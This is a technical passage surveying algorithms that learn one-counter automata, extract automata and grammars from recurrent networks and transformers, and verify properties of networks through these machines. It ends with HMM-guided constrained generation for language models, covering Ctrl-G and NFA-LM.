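Bruyère and colleagues' algorithm asks polynomially many equivalence and partial equivalence queries. Its running time, memory and number of other queries can grow exponentially with the number of states, the number of symbols and the length of the longest counterexample. In tests on random automata over four symbols, 26 of 100 runs reached the 20-minute limit when the target had four states, and 84 of 100 did when it had five. They caution that random automata lack the structure of real ones. They also applied the learner to validating JSON documents.

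A deeper problem for any learner that waits for the repetition is that the repeating part can be exponentially larger than the automaton. In 2025, Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith gave an example much like the earlier one with primes. Its strings have the form *aⁿ pᵢ bⁿ⁻¹ a*, where the symbol *pᵢ* stands for a prime *i* that divides *n*. A small automaton can read *pᵢ* before it starts counting modulo *i*, but the graph repeats only after as many columns as the product of the primes. The repeating part has 12 states for the primes 2 and 3, and 4,620 for the primes up to 11, although an automaton with about 30 states recognises the latter language. Knowing the counter values doesn't make the graph any smaller.

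### Finding the smallest automaton with a SAT solver

The 2024 method of Mathew and colleagues avoids looking for the repetition. Their learner, MinOCA, marks each symbol with 0 if the counter was at zero before the automaton read it, and with 1 if the counter was positive. The automata in their work accept by state alone, so one for *aⁿbⁿ* can leave the counter at 0 on the first *a* and raise it on each later *a*. The counter then reaches 0 just before the last *b*, and *aaabbb* becomes

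a⁰ a⁰ a¹ b¹ b¹ b⁰.

A DFA can process the marked string without counting, because the marks already record the results of the zero tests. MinOCA fills a table with acceptance and counter values, then looks for the smallest DFA that fits the table and in which no state has two conflicting counter moves. Adding the recorded moves to this DFA turns it into a one-counter automaton. Finding the smallest DFA is NP-hard, so MinOCA uses a SAT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical constraints.

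The teacher must return a shortest string on which the hypothesis and the target differ, either in acceptance or in counter value. If the target has *K* states, the counter never exceeds *K*⁴ on such a string, and each counter value has at most *K* different rows. Every counterexample adds a row, so *K*⁵ + 1 equivalence queries are enough.

The learned automaton is the smallest one whose counter always agrees with the teacher's. No polynomial-time learner can guarantee the smallest automaton unless P = NP, because such a learner could be used to minimise a known automaton by making that automaton the teacher, and minimisation is NP-complete.

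Mathew and colleagues ran MinOCA and the program of Bruyère and colleagues on 400 random automata of each size, with five minutes for each:

| States in the target | Learned by MinOCA | Learned by the earlier program | Average states, MinOCA | Average states, earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 247 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 400 | 37 | 7.9 | 40.7 |
| 12 | 361 | 29 | 9.4 | 28.4 |
| 15 | 31 | 13 | 9.0 | 85.1 |

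The averages cover only successful runs. The earlier program's equivalence test is approximate, so some of its successes may be wrong. For ten states, MinOCA needed 3.3 equivalence queries on average, compared with a bound of 100,001. The SAT solver limits how far the method scales. In a second set of tests with 12-state targets, the solver took 112 of the 113 seconds in an average run.

### Learning without counter values

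OL*, the 2025 algorithm of Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith, runs in polynomial time and needs no counter values. It also learns automata that can reset the counter to 0 in one step. An automaton needs a reset for strings of the form *aᵐbⁿcaᵏbᵏc* with *m* greater than *n*, because it has to discard the unmatched *a*'s at the first *c* before it can count again.

OL* guesses the number of states *n*, starting from 1, and uses L* to find a DFA that agrees with the target on all strings up to some length. It then looks for groups of DFA states that represent the same target state at regularly spaced counter values. To find a group, it takes a DFA state that only long strings reach, splits the shortest of these strings into *xyʳz*, and repeats *y* more times. If *y* is a loop that raises the counter by *d*, all the resulting strings reach the same target state, with counter values *d* apart. OL*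 can't determine which split has this property, but it can try them all because there are only polynomially many.

The learner gives each group a colour, and each colour becomes a state of the new automaton. For *aⁿbⁿ*, repeating *a* produces the sequence *aⁱ*, *aⁱ⁺¹*, *aⁱ⁺²* and so on, which gets the first colour. Appending *b* to every string leads to a new sequence of DFA states, which gets the second colour. Appending another *b* leads to the same sequence shifted by one place. The learner therefore keeps the second colour and records that *b* lowers the counter by 1. The two colours are the states A and B of the graph above. If a split produces more than *n*³ colours, the learner abandons it and tries the next split.

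The automaton OL* learns is at most polynomially larger than the smallest one, but the polynomials are enormous. For a target with two states, the proof requires a DFA that agrees with the target on all strings up to a length of at least 10²⁷ symbols, and it bounds the result at 708,588 states. Guha, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms*, consider OL* impractical for this reason.

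### Merging states instead of solving constraints

Guha and colleagues mark symbols as MinOCA does but replace the SAT solver with state merging. Their passive learner, OPNI, takes labelled strings along with the counter value of every prefix. It marks the symbols and gives the marked strings to RPNI, the DFA learner that PAPNI also uses. OPNI also adds examples that stop RPNI from merging two states when the same symbol changes the counter differently in each, provided the counter is zero in both states or positive in both.

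In one of their examples, the counter is at 0 after both ε and *b*. Reading *b* next leaves it at 0 after ε but raises it to 1 after *b*, so ε and *b* need different states. The counter is at 1 after *a*, so *a* can share a state with ε, and the automaton can still distinguish them by testing the counter for zero.

Guha and colleagues learn from queries by running OPNI inside MinOCA's loop, a method they call OCA-L*. OPNI doesn't look for the smallest automaton, so its successive proposals can keep growing, and OCA-L* may never finish. In practice, OCA-L* scales much better than MinOCA. On random one-counter automata, MinOCA learned none with more than 15 states in five minutes, while OCA-L* learned larger ones.

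Both methods are faster when the input symbols determine the counter's moves. Given 20 minutes per automaton of this kind, OCA-L* learned most of those with up to 60 states and nearly half of those with 100. MinOCA learned none with more than 20 states. The tests used only 40 automata of each size.

| Learner | Queries besides membership | Cost | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neider and Löding, for moves fixed by the input | equivalence, partial equivalence | exponential in the worst case | can be exponential |
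| Bruyère and colleagues | counter value, equivalence, partial equivalence | exponential in the worst case | can be exponential |
| Mathew and colleagues, MinOCA | counter value, shortest counterexample | polynomially many queries, plus SAT solving | smallest with the teacher's counter values |
| Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith, OL* | shortest counterexample | polynomial, but impractical | polynomial in the smallest |
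| Guha and colleagues | counter value, shortest counterexample | fast in tests, may never finish | no bound |

### Which of these queries a network can answer

A network answers membership queries directly, and random tests can replace equivalence queries. Partial equivalence queries also need sampling, because limiting the counter doesn't limit string length. For example, the counter never exceeds 1 on `()()()…`, however long the string is.

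A shortest counterexample is harder to find when the teacher is a network. If the teacher is an automaton, a program can search pairs of configurations, but with a network it has to try all strings in order of length. This takes little compute while counterexamples are short. In MinOCA's runs on ten-state targets, the longest counterexample averaged about five symbols, and a five-letter alphabet has only 3,906 strings of up to that length.

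The last query takes the most computation because there is no counterexample to find, so the search has to continue up to the theoretical bound. For MinOCA that bound is 2*K*⁵ symbols, or 486 for a three-state target, which is far too long for exhaustive testing to be practical. Stopping earlier means losing the guarantee that the automaton is exact.

Counter-value queries are the main obstacle, because a network has no designated counter to read. For brackets, the analyst can avoid these queries by fixing the counter's moves in advance, with +1 for `(` and −1 for `)`. The versions of MinOCA and OCA-L* for automata with fixed moves need no counter values from the network. But they ignore or reject every string on which the counter would fall below zero, so the analyst should test strings such as `)(` separately, as with PAPNI.

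An analyst can also get a count from whether the network accepts a string, but only if they know the language's counting rule. For balanced brackets, they can start with a prefix of `(`'s and append one `)` at a time until the network accepts. The number of `)`'s appended is the network's count of the depth. This takes one query per level.

### Reading a count from an LSTM

The other source of counter values is the network's internal memory, since a component of an LSTM's memory vector can act as a counter. To find such a component, an analyst can run the network on strings with known counts and plot each component against the count. If a component follows a straight line, dividing its value by the slope and rounding gives a whole number for every prefix.

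The component may also go below zero, which a one-counter automaton's counter can't do. To recognize strings with equally many *a*'s and *b*'s, for example, a network can store the signed difference between the two counts. The analyst would then use the absolute value as the count and let the learner find separate states for "more *a*'s" and "more *b*'s".

Drift limits how long the readings stay correct. In the earlier example, a component adds 0.99 for each *a* and subtracts 0.98 for each *b*. Dividing by 0.99 makes the count exact while the network reads *a*'s, but after *aⁿbⁿ* about 0.01*n* is left over. Once *n* reaches 50, this rounds to 1 instead of 0, and a learner that uses the rounded value would treat the counter as positive when it should be zero.

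Published tests show how such limits affect classification. For example, the earlier LSTM for *aⁿbⁿ* was correct only up to *n* = 256. In *Recurrent Neural Network based Counter Automata*, Leal Andrés and Lago-Fernández trained an LSTM on brackets nested at most 13 deep and found that it didn't generalise to very deep strings. Classification results don't give the error in the count, so an analyst should measure that separately on the network being studied.

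OPNI cannot average out a wrong reading. If two prefixes should share a state but a rounding error gives them different counter moves, OPNI assigns them separate states, and the automaton gains a state that exists only because of the error. A simple precaution is to discard strings on which the reading jumps by more than 1 at a single symbol or falls near the midpoint between two whole numbers.

### Extraction from ordinary trained networks

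Both halves of such an extraction exist for finite automata. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used a trained RNN as the teacher for L* and extracted accurate DFAs even from networks with large state vectors. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) instead merged states and recovered faithful automata from RNNs trained on each of the Tomita languages. Their results improved with more data and with continued training after the network had learned the language perfectly. They found that this continued training compresses the network's internal state space.

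A counter version would label strings with the network, read a count for every prefix and pass both to OPNI. The counter learners above were tested only with known automata or, in the JSON study, a document validator as teachers, so it remains open how well they would handle a trained network's errors and drifting counts.

Transformers raise a further difficulty, because they have no memory component that goes up by 1 at each symbol. An attention head can compute the fraction of *a*'s so far, and multiplying this by the number of symbols gives the count. In a string of 1,000 symbols, one more *a* changes the fraction by only 0.001, so an error of 0.0005 can change the rounded count. A transformer can also combine several counts. A program in a counting language such as C-RASP may therefore be a better target than a one-counter automaton, but none of the learners above produces such programs.

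### Networks with a built-in counter

If a network is built around a counter, there is no need to search for one. The network of Leal Andrés and Lago-Fernández stores a probability for each state and a probability for each counter value. At every symbol, its weights determine the next state and one of four actions: raise the counter, lower it, leave it unchanged or reset it to 0. These choices depend on the current state, the symbol and whether the counter is zero, as in a one-counter automaton.

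The network also assigns probabilities to the actions, so gradient descent can train them. If the counter is at 0 and the network raises it with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it alone, the new value is 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9. This uncertainty builds up quickly, so even if the network raises the counter with probability 0.99 at each step, the chance that it is at exactly 100 after 100 steps is only 37%. Leal Andrés and Lago-Fernández therefore add a penalty during training that pushes each probability towards 0 or 1. Once they are nearly 0 or 1, one can read the automaton's transitions from the weights.

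Networks with 20 states and 20 counter values were trained on *aⁿbⁿ*, balanced parentheses and the Tomita languages. On every problem, the network converged to a deterministic automaton that captured the language correctly. It also used the counter on nearly all the regular languages, so it needed fewer states.

An LSTM with the same number of parameters trained faster, but only the counter network stayed accurate on brackets nested far deeper than in training. The learned weights depend on whether the counter is zero, not on its range, so the range can be extended after training. This design has to be chosen before training, so it doesn't help an analyst explain an existing LSTM or transformer.

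## Verifying a property on the extracted machine and applying the result to the network

The first section opened with the question of whether a bracket-checking network ever accepts a string that begins with a closing bracket. Suppose extraction has returned the grammar S → ε | (S)S, which generates exactly Dyck-1. A program can determine in a few steps whether this grammar generates such a string, but the answer may not hold for the network.

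### The check on the grammar

A three-state DFA accepts the forbidden strings. It starts in state 0 and moves to state 1, the only accepting state, if the first symbol is `)`, or to state 2 if it is `(`. It then stays in that state, whatever follows.

The program combines the grammar with this DFA by the construction described earlier. Three states give nine new variables, such as S₀₁ for the strings generated by S that take the DFA from state 0 to state 1. The empty string doesn't change the DFA's state, so the rule S → ε becomes S₀₀ → ε, S₁₁ → ε and S₂₂ → ε. The rule S → (S)S becomes 27 rules, one for each choice of the starting state, the state before the closing bracket and the final state.

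A forbidden string takes the DFA from state 0 to state 1, so S₀₁ is the starting variable. It has three rules:

- S₀₁ → ( S₂₀ ) S₁₁
- S₀₁ → ( S₂₁ ) S₁₁
- S₀₁ → ( S₂₂ ) S₂₁

In its first round, the emptiness test marks S₀₀, S₁₁ and S₂₂, which produce the empty string. The second round marks S₀₂ because of the rule S₀₂ → ( S₂₂ ) S₂₂. The third round adds nothing, so the test stops with S₀₁ unmarked. Each rule for S₀₁ needs either S₂₀ or S₂₁, and neither can produce a string because the DFA never leaves state 2. The grammar therefore generates no forbidden string, and the verdict is "safe".

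When a property fails, the same test can produce a string that violates it. Suppose the property forbids strings that begin with two opening brackets. The test marks the starting variable, and if the program recorded which rule marked each variable, it can follow those rules to build the string `(())`.

### A target for which the proof fails

Da Silva and Yovine built a synthetic target, E2b, that accepts every Dyck-1 string, with or without one extra closing bracket in front. It therefore accepts `)`, `)()` and `)(())`, all of which the property forbids. The gated version of VPL\* rejects every ill-matched string, and E2b behaves like Dyck-1 on the well-matched ones, so the algorithm returned a two-rule grammar for Dyck-1. The proof above is valid for that grammar, even though E2b violates the property.

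The choice of class determined the check's result before the learner made any queries, because a well-matched grammar generates no string that begins with `)`. An analyst should look for this circularity whenever the property concerns strings that the class excludes.

The random test at the end of the run doesn't reveal the problem, because it compares the grammar with the gated answers, and both reject `)`. The guarantee with ε = δ = 0.005 holds for the gated target but doesn't cover E2b's behaviour on ill-matched strings. Da Silva and Yovine's separate detector did query E2b on such strings, and E2b accepted 134 of 708 probes. Every ill-matched string that E2b accepts begins with `)`, so each of these acceptances violates the property.

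Testing the target on unfiltered strings would also have exposed the problem. Suppose each random string ends with probability 0.01 at every step and otherwise gains a bracket of either kind with equal probability. About 0.87% of these strings are violations that E2b accepts. A test on 1,199 random strings, the size of the first test at ε = δ = 0.005, would miss all the violations only about three times in 100,000. The precaution matters just as much for trained networks, since the bidirectional transformer described earlier also accepted ill-matched strings.

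### What each verdict establishes about the network

If the machine accepts a forbidden string, the analyst can run that string on the network. If the network also accepts it, the network definitely violates the property, however inaccurate the machine is on other strings. If the network rejects it, the violation is spurious, and the learner can use the string as a counterexample to correct the machine.

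Spurious violations can be common. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network on event sequences from a model of a cruise controller. The property was that no brake event occurs before the driver has accelerated or switched the controller on. Seven extractions finished, and five of the resulting DFAs violated the property. All seven DFAs had exceeded the limit on their size, so they were rough approximations. Mayr and colleagues then generated two million sequences and found none that violated the property and was accepted by both one of these DFAs and the network. This search doesn't prove that the network satisfies the property, but it found no evidence that the network shares the DFAs' violations.

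A "safe" verdict is harder to transfer to the network. If the machine accepts no forbidden string, it disagrees with the network on every forbidden string the network accepts, so the probability of a violation is at most the probability of a disagreement. With ε = 0.005, up to 5,000 violations per million inputs remain possible, and the bound itself has up to a δ chance of being wrong.

If some strings are ten times as likely in use as in the test distribution, the bound could rise to 50,000 per million. The bound offers no protection against an attacker who chooses the inputs, because the attacker needs only one violation.

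The bound can also be uninformative when forbidden strings are rare. Half of all non-empty strings over two equally likely brackets begin with `)`, so a bound of 0.5% on all strings means the network accepts at most about 1% of the forbidden ones. But if only 0.1% of the test strings were forbidden, the same bound would allow the network to accept every one of them. The analyst should then draw test strings from the forbidden set itself. To show with 99.5% confidence that the network accepts at most one forbidden string in a million, the analyst must test about 5.3 million of them and find that the network accepts none.

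Such a test doesn't need an extracted machine, but in practice the machine can help by directing the search towards violations that random strings would rarely hit.

Other methods verify the network directly and so avoid the extraction error. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, enclose the values inside an RNN in intervals and split the intervals where the approximation is too loose. Their result applies to the network itself, but they verify only a local property, that small changes to a given input do not change the network's classification. Proving this for one input does not prove a property of all strings that begin with `)`.

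### Checking the property during learning

Extracting a complete machine before checking it can waste a great deal of work, since an early, crude hypothesis may already point to a violation. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, therefore check the property on every DFA that L\* proposes. The specification is a DFA for the allowed strings. Each round of the method works as follows:

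1. L\* queries the network until it can propose a DFA.
2. A program checks whether the proposed DFA accepts only allowed strings.
3. If the DFA accepts a forbidden string, the program runs that string on the network. If the network accepts it, the run ends with a real violation. Otherwise, L\* uses the string to correct the DFA.
4. If the DFA is safe, a random test looks for strings that the network accepts and the DFA rejects. Any such string goes back to L\*. If the test finds none, the run ends with the verdict "property satisfied".

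The random test only needs to look for strings that the network accepts and the DFA rejects. Every violation is such a string, because the network accepts it, the specification forbids it, and a safe DFA rejects everything the specification forbids. The DFA may accept strings that the network rejects, as long as the specification allows them, so it can be much simpler than a faithful copy of the network.

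To test the method, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states and trained an LSTM to imitate each. They made 138 specifications by turning some of the DFAs' rejecting states into accepting ones, so a violation was always a mistake by the LSTM. They compared three methods with a limit of ten minutes per run:

| Method | Average time | Specifications with a violation found | Average length of the violation | Average membership queries |
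|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing of the network | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extracting a DFA, then checking it | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Checking during learning | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Checking during learning was about 21 times as fast as checking afterwards and found more than three times as many violations. It also produced smaller final DFAs, with an average of 26 states instead of 319. Random testing still found violations for 13 more specifications, so running both is worthwhile when there is time.

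Even when the method reports no violation, its guarantee is no stronger than that of random testing. With ε and δ both 0.0005, estimating the error rate would take about 16.6 million samples, but the test in step 4 only checks for disagreements, so it starts at about 16,600.

The method of choosing strings made a large difference. In a second comparison with a limit of 300 seconds, sampling from the proposed DFA found violations for 109 specifications, sampling strings letter by letter found them for 94, and an A\* search guided by the network's output found them for only 30. The A\* search favoured strings whose output was close to the acceptance threshold, but the mistakes were on other strings.

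The DFA can also show that a violation is one of many similar ones. In one run, the violation was *abcee*, and reading *abce* returned the DFA to its initial state. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated this loop from 1 to 100 times before the final *e*, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 strings. They automated the search for such "faulty flows", counting a loop if more than 20 of the 100 strings it produced were violations. They found a faulty flow for 81 of the 109 violations, which suggests that most of these mistakes were systematic.

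They also trained seven networks to recognise chains of contact between people, as in contact tracing. The specification allowed any sequence in which each person had met the next, regardless of when. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data, but checking during learning found a violation in every one, in less than half a second on average. Each violation consisted of two people with no recorded contact. However, the training sequences had 5 to 15 people, so the violations were shorter than any sequence the networks had trained on.

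Mayr and colleagues learn only the set of strings that the network accepts and the property forbids, rather than a model of the whole network. If any membership query returns "yes", the queried string is a real violation, and the run can stop. L\* begins by querying the empty string and each single symbol, so on E2b it would find the violation `)` within its first three queries.

The property can be any program that classifies strings, because the learner only needs the program's output. A non-regular property such as "accept only balanced brackets" is therefore no harder to specify than a regular one. This doesn't contradict the undecidability results, because finding no violations gives only a statistical guarantee that the property holds.

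That guarantee does not rule out real faults. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on Dyck-2 with a neutral letter and checked it against its own specification, with five runs at each of three settings. At each setting, at least three runs finished within the time limit, and one run found a violation. An analyst who had made only one of the other runs would have found no violation.

In another experiment, they checked a classifier of computer logs. On a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, it had never labelled an abnormal log as normal. The property was that it should never label a log as normal if the log contains any of 12 symbols seen only in abnormal logs. Every run found violations, the first within seconds on average.

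### Replacing the DFA with a grammar

Khmelnitsky and colleagues suggest that a context-free grammar might suit language-processing networks better than a DFA. Using a VPG changes three parts of the loop but keeps its overall structure.

For the check in step 2, the program uses the product construction and emptiness test from the beginning of this section if the specification is regular, or the inclusion test for VPAs if it is visibly pushdown.

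The random test in step 4 must draw from all strings, including ill-matched ones. If it draws only well-matched strings, or replaces the network's answers with "no" as the gated policy does, the method will wrongly classify E2b as safe. When the test finds an ill-matched string that the network accepts, the program should check it against the specification before passing it to the learner. On E2b, this check would identify `)` as a violation immediately.

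If the specification allows the string, the learner has a different problem. Suppose a network accepts `(`, which doesn't violate the specification because it doesn't begin with a closing bracket. A well-matched VPG can't generate this string, so the learner can't correct its grammar and will keep finding the same disagreement. The analyst can switch to Alur and Madhusudan's broader VPAs, or use the grammar only for well-matched strings and bound the violations among the rest by sampling the network directly.

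A faulty flow in a DFA repeats one loop, but in a grammar it has two pieces that must repeat together, one on each side of a variable that reappears in its own derivation. Since S can become (S), an analyst who finds a violation inside one pair of brackets can wrap it in 2, 3 or 100 pairs and run each version on the network to see whether the fault persists at greater depth.

### The probability that a constraint holds

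Verifying a language model often means finding how likely its output is to satisfy a constraint. We can compute this probability exactly for a weighted machine. For example, the forbidden strings had a total probability of 1/3 under the earlier PDFA. The largest machines that researchers have used in this way are hidden Markov models (HMMs) that imitate large language models.

An HMM moves at random between hidden states and outputs one token from each state it enters. It is a WFA whose weights are probabilities. In the matrix for token *x*, the entry from state *z* to state *z′* is the probability of moving from *z* to *z′* times the probability that *z′* outputs *x*.

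Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, introduced Ctrl-G, a method that uses an HMM to make a language model's output satisfy a constraint. They sample text from the language model, train an HMM on it and write the constraint as a DFA. Let g(t, z, s) be the probability that the output will satisfy the constraint, given that after *t* of *n* tokens the HMM is in state *z* and the DFA is in state *s*. After the last token, it is 1 if *s* accepts and 0 otherwise. Working backwards,

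g(t, z, s) = Σ p(z′ | z) p(x | z′) g(t + 1, z′, δ(s, x)),

where the sum runs over all next hidden states *z′* and tokens *x*, and δ(s, x) is the DFA's next state. For a DFA with *m* edges and an HMM with *h* hidden states, sampling *n* tokens takes time on the order of *nmh*².

Suppose an output has three tokens, each *a* or *b*, and must contain at least one *b*. The HMM has two hidden states. State X outputs *b* with probability 0.1 and state Y with probability 0.5. The first state is X or Y with equal probability, and the HMM stays in the same state with probability 0.8 at each step. If the first token is *a*, the recurrence gives a probability of 0.448 that the output will satisfy the constraint. That probability is 1 if the first token is *b*, because the output already contains a *b*.

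Ctrl-G multiplies these numbers by the language model's next-token probabilities. If those are 0.7 for *a* and 0.3 for *b*, the products are 0.313 and 0.3, which rescale to probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A simpler tool that only blocks impossible tokens would leave the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3, since both tokens can still lead to a valid output. It would then have to force a *b* at the last position more often, even where *b* was unnatural.

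The figure 0.448 is exact for the HMM but only an estimate for the language model. If the language model's true probability of producing a *b* after *a* were 0.2, the correct probability for *a* as the first token would be 0.32 instead of 0.51. The output would still satisfy the constraint, because a token that makes the constraint impossible always gets a weight of 0. Ctrl-G therefore guarantees that outputs satisfy the constraint, but it does not guarantee that they appear as often as they would if one sampled from the language model and kept only the valid outputs.

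Zhang and colleagues applied Ctrl-G to TULU2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained an HMM with 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters on 5 million samples. In tests on stories, the output had to contain given phrases, have a given length or both. Ctrl-G satisfied the constraints every time, while GPT-4 did so in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. Human raters gave GPT-4's continuations an average quality score of 4.40 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for Ctrl-G's. These results show that the HMM is accurate enough to guide generation, but they don't measure the error in its probabilities.

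An analyst who wants to use the HMM for verification needs to know that error. If the HMM and the language model are at total variation distance *d*, the probability of any property differs by at most *d* between them. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, and a standard inequality bounds *d* by the square root of half the divergence. The divergence adds up over tokens, so 0.1 per token becomes 3.2 over 32 tokens. This gives a bound of 1.26, which is useless because *d* never exceeds 1. The analyst can check the HMM's figure for common events by sampling from the language model, but sampling is impractical for an event with a probability of one in a billion, and the probability computed exactly from the HMM may be far from the language model's.

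The match also depends on the kind of text. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) describes an HMM trained on continuations of 2,000 maths prompts, because mathematical reasoning differs so much from ordinary prose. Letting the HMM overfit to this text improved control. An analyst should therefore train the HMM on the inputs that the property concerns. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) extends the approach from yes-or-no constraints to the expected probability that a text has some attribute.

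For some constraints, the DFA grows exponentially and becomes too large for Ctrl-G. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) instead uses a nondeterministic automaton, which can be far smaller. Calculating the HMM's probability exactly is then intractable in general, because one string may have many accepting runs. The paper's method, NFA-LM, estimates this probability from random samples, to within a chosen relative error and with a chosen confidence.

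The evaluation of NFA-LM used 500 constraints and a 128-state HMM for the language model Gemma-4-E2B. NFA-LM satisfied all 500 in 28.5 seconds on average, while Ctrl-G finished only 217 within the 256-second limit. XGrammar, which only blocks impossible tokens, also satisfied all 500 and took 2.5 seconds, but its text scored 1.84 out of 4 for quality, compared with 2.48 for NFA-LM. In one case, XGrammar wrote a complete sentence, then repeated the word "end" 46 times before meeting the constraint.

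NFA-LM approximates the HMM's probabilities, and the HMM itself approximates the language model. NFA-LM's estimates had a relative error of at most 0.32% on the 232 constraints for which Sun and Meel could compute the HMM's exact probabilities. The proven bound is much weaker. It limits the total variation distance from exact HMM guidance to the number of tokens times the permitted relative error, which is 6.4 for 64 tokens and an error of 10%. Neither figure includes the difference between the HMM and the language model, as Sun and Meel acknowledge.

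They consider context-free constraints impractical for now, because the best general method takes time proportional to *n*⁵⁷ for *n* tokens. Balanced brackets are much easier, since the grammar S → ε | (S)S derives each string in only one way. Let A and B be the HMM's matrices for `(` and `)`, and let M(ℓ) be the matrix of probabilities that the HMM outputs a balanced string of length ℓ while moving from one given state to another. Then M(0) is the identity matrix, and for even ℓ above 0

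M(ℓ) = Σ A M(i) B M(ℓ − 2 − i),

where *i* runs over the even numbers from 0 to ℓ − 2. If both brackets always have probability ½, this gives M(4) = 1/8, which is correct because 2 of the 16 strings of length 4 are balanced. For 128 hidden states and strings of up to 64 tokens, the calculation takes about 600 matrix multiplications. With 32,768 hidden states, each matrix would have more than a billion entries.
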